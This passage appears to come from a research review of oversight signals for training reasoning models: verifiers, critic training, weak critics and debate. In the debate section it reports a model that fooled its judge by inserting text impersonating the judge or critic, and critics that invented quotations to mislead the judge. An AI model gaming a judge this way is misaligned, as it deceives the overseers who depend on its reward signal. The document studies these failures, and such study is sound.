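| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

These figures assume that the analysis gets full marks whenever the scores agree. A model that can't fix a flaw in its proof gets more reward if it admits the flaw, but a model that fixes the flaw gets far more.

This rewards honesty only as far as the verifier can judge it. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, a model that also overlooks or hides the flaw earns 1.00, while one that truthfully gives itself a 0 earns only 0.76.

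As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to catch, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers eventually automated the labeling:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw, also several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes its label.
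4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the data.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers found that its labels agreed well with experts'. It relies on the fact that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of mistake.

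Experts graded the finished model's best proofs, which it had found through long searches with repeated verification. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These grades are good evidence that the model hadn't merely learned to get high scores from its verifier. But they apply to the whole system, so they don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

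### Why a corrected answer isn't enough

A developer could also judge a critique by whether it helps. One model, the actor, answers a question. Another, the critic, comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The critic earns a reward if the revised answer is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that critics trained this way were too cautious. They seldom led the actor to spoil a correct answer, but they didn't get much better at helping it fix wrong ones.

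Another reward scheme gave the critic 1 when the actor corrected a wrong answer and 0.2 when it kept a right one. This made critics too aggressive. They helped the actor fix more wrong answers but also led it to change correct ones.

For example, suppose a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and the actor gets half the questions right. Suppose also that when the critic objects, the actor fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 30% of its right ones. If the critic always objects, 45% of the answers end up correct, compared with 50% if it always approves. The critic therefore does best by always approving if the reward is for correct revised answers. With the other reward, it gets an average of 0.17 by always objecting (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2) and 0.10 by always approving, so it does better by objecting even though this leaves fewer answers correct.

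A critic that identified which answers were wrong could avoid both problems. Xi and colleagues therefore reward only the verdict in the first stage of training, giving the critic a reward of 1 if it correctly says whether the original answer is right. In the second stage they reward correct revisions, but add 0.2 for a correct verdict and penalize the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage behavior.

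They tested this with Qwen2.5-3B as both actor and critic on competition mathematics:

| Training of the critic | Correct final answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitating example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Best earlier reinforcement learning method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

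Most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding verdicts, and less from using two stages, since the second stage alone came within a point of the full method. The gain over having no critic also includes the effect of giving the actor a second attempt.

Rewarding the verdict brings back the problem of right verdicts given for bad reasons. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions and critique answers at the same time, and also found this reward noisy. They got better results with equal numbers of right and wrong answers to critique. A 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were 78.6% accurate with this balanced mix, but 74.9% accurate with the unfiltered mix, which had more wrong answers.

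All these rewards for critiques require an answer key. Xi and colleagues' critic can work without one after training, but a developer couldn't train it this way on problems whose answers nobody knows.

### Can a weak critic teach a stronger model?

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a weak model can supervise a stronger one by suggesting what to reconsider, without having to solve the task or give a verdict. They first had strong models answer questions, read a weaker model's critique and revise their answers. These are the results with one attempt per question:

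| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 50.5% | 52.0% | +1.5 points |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% | +10.5 points |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.7% | 75.0% | +3.3 points |

Only the improvement at following instructions is large. The gain is about three questions out of 198 in science and two problems out of 60 in mathematics.

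The gains on science questions looked larger when the model had 16 attempts and needed only one correct answer, with its score rising from 83.8% to 90.4%. But these are multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing would get at least one of 16 attempts right 99% of the time. A critique can therefore raise this score just by making the model change its answer more often.

The experiment also has no condition in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique, so the gains could come partly from the extra attempt, which the strong model working alone didn't get. The closest substitute is a condition that used deliberately bad critiques, where possible ones that had led the model to spoil a correct answer. Even with these, accuracy at following instructions rose by 6.7 points to 68.3% with one attempt, compared with a gain of 10.5 points with ordinary critiques.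 Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with the critic's advice.

Jin and colleagues also used weak critiques in training:

1. The strong model answers a question, the weak model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises it.
2. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. They run the strong model on its original answer with the critique in view and record the probability it gives to each possible next word.
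4. They train the strong model to give similar probabilities without seeing the critique.

Accuracy on instruction following rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. Accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The held-out set had only 121 questions, and someone would have had to look at its results to know when to stop.

Requiring the revised answer to be correct makes this less like weak oversight, because the developer needs an answer key to choose which of the weak model's suggestions to train on. With the same key, the developer could train the strong model on its own correct answers, or on correct revisions made without a critic. Comparing this method with those two would show whether the weak critic added anything.

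### Debate as a reward

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using the answer key only to measure the results. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge gave eight independent verdicts on the final answer. The reward was the share of favorable verdicts. In debate, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r.

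The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

Debate prevented most of this. The judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline scored 72.6% and a model trained with the answer key scored 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall.

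Debate training was also slower, which could explain part of the delay in exploiting the judge. It used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The baseline exploited this judge even faster. Debate helped, and debate with a rebuttal from the solution's author helped more, nearly matching the accuracy of ordinary debate with the normal judge. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, much as in the debates without training described earlier. A rebuttal may therefore help most when the judge can't work through the problem alone.

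The arguments were often bad even when the results were good. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused authors of misreading the problem, and the authors replied in capital letters. The researchers had told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but all critics learned to attack because they were rewarded for attacking.

Debate training also worked only with restrictions. In early experiments without a word limit, critics won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

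In an extra experiment, a critic learned to give correct verdicts when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This points to a limit in the judge, since a critic can detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince a weak overseer.

### What each signal demands of the overseer

In V1-PairRL, Critique-RL and the weak-critic training, an answer key or tests provided many of the judgments an overseer would otherwise have to make. Shao and colleagues relied on experts to get their verifier started. Only the debate experiments trained a model throughout on the judgments of a weaker overseer, and they covered one subject and two closely related models.

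Training on comparisons still requires someone to check whether the winning solutions are correct. As the model improves, its solutions may become closer in quality while still differing in length and style. The overseer then has to ignore length and style in the cases where correctness is hardest to judge.

Training on **verdicts** requires an overseer that isn't fooled by any kind of wrong solution the model can discover. A low average false positive rate isn't enough, because if the overseer accepts one kind of wrong solution more often than correct ones, training can make that kind common, however rare it was in the original test.

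With **critiques**, the overseer has to check whether objections are true and notice when the critic should have made none. A critic rewarded for winning will object to correct solutions, while one rewarded for avoiding harm may approve wrong ones. If the reward depends on the revised answer, the overseer also has to judge that answer.

All three signals need new checks as training continues. For example, experts could examine a random sample of recently accepted solutions. If they check 60 and find no errors, probably fewer than 5% of accepted solutions are wrong, assuming the experts don't miss the same errors as the overseer. They would need to repeat this regularly, because the result covers only what the model was writing at the time.
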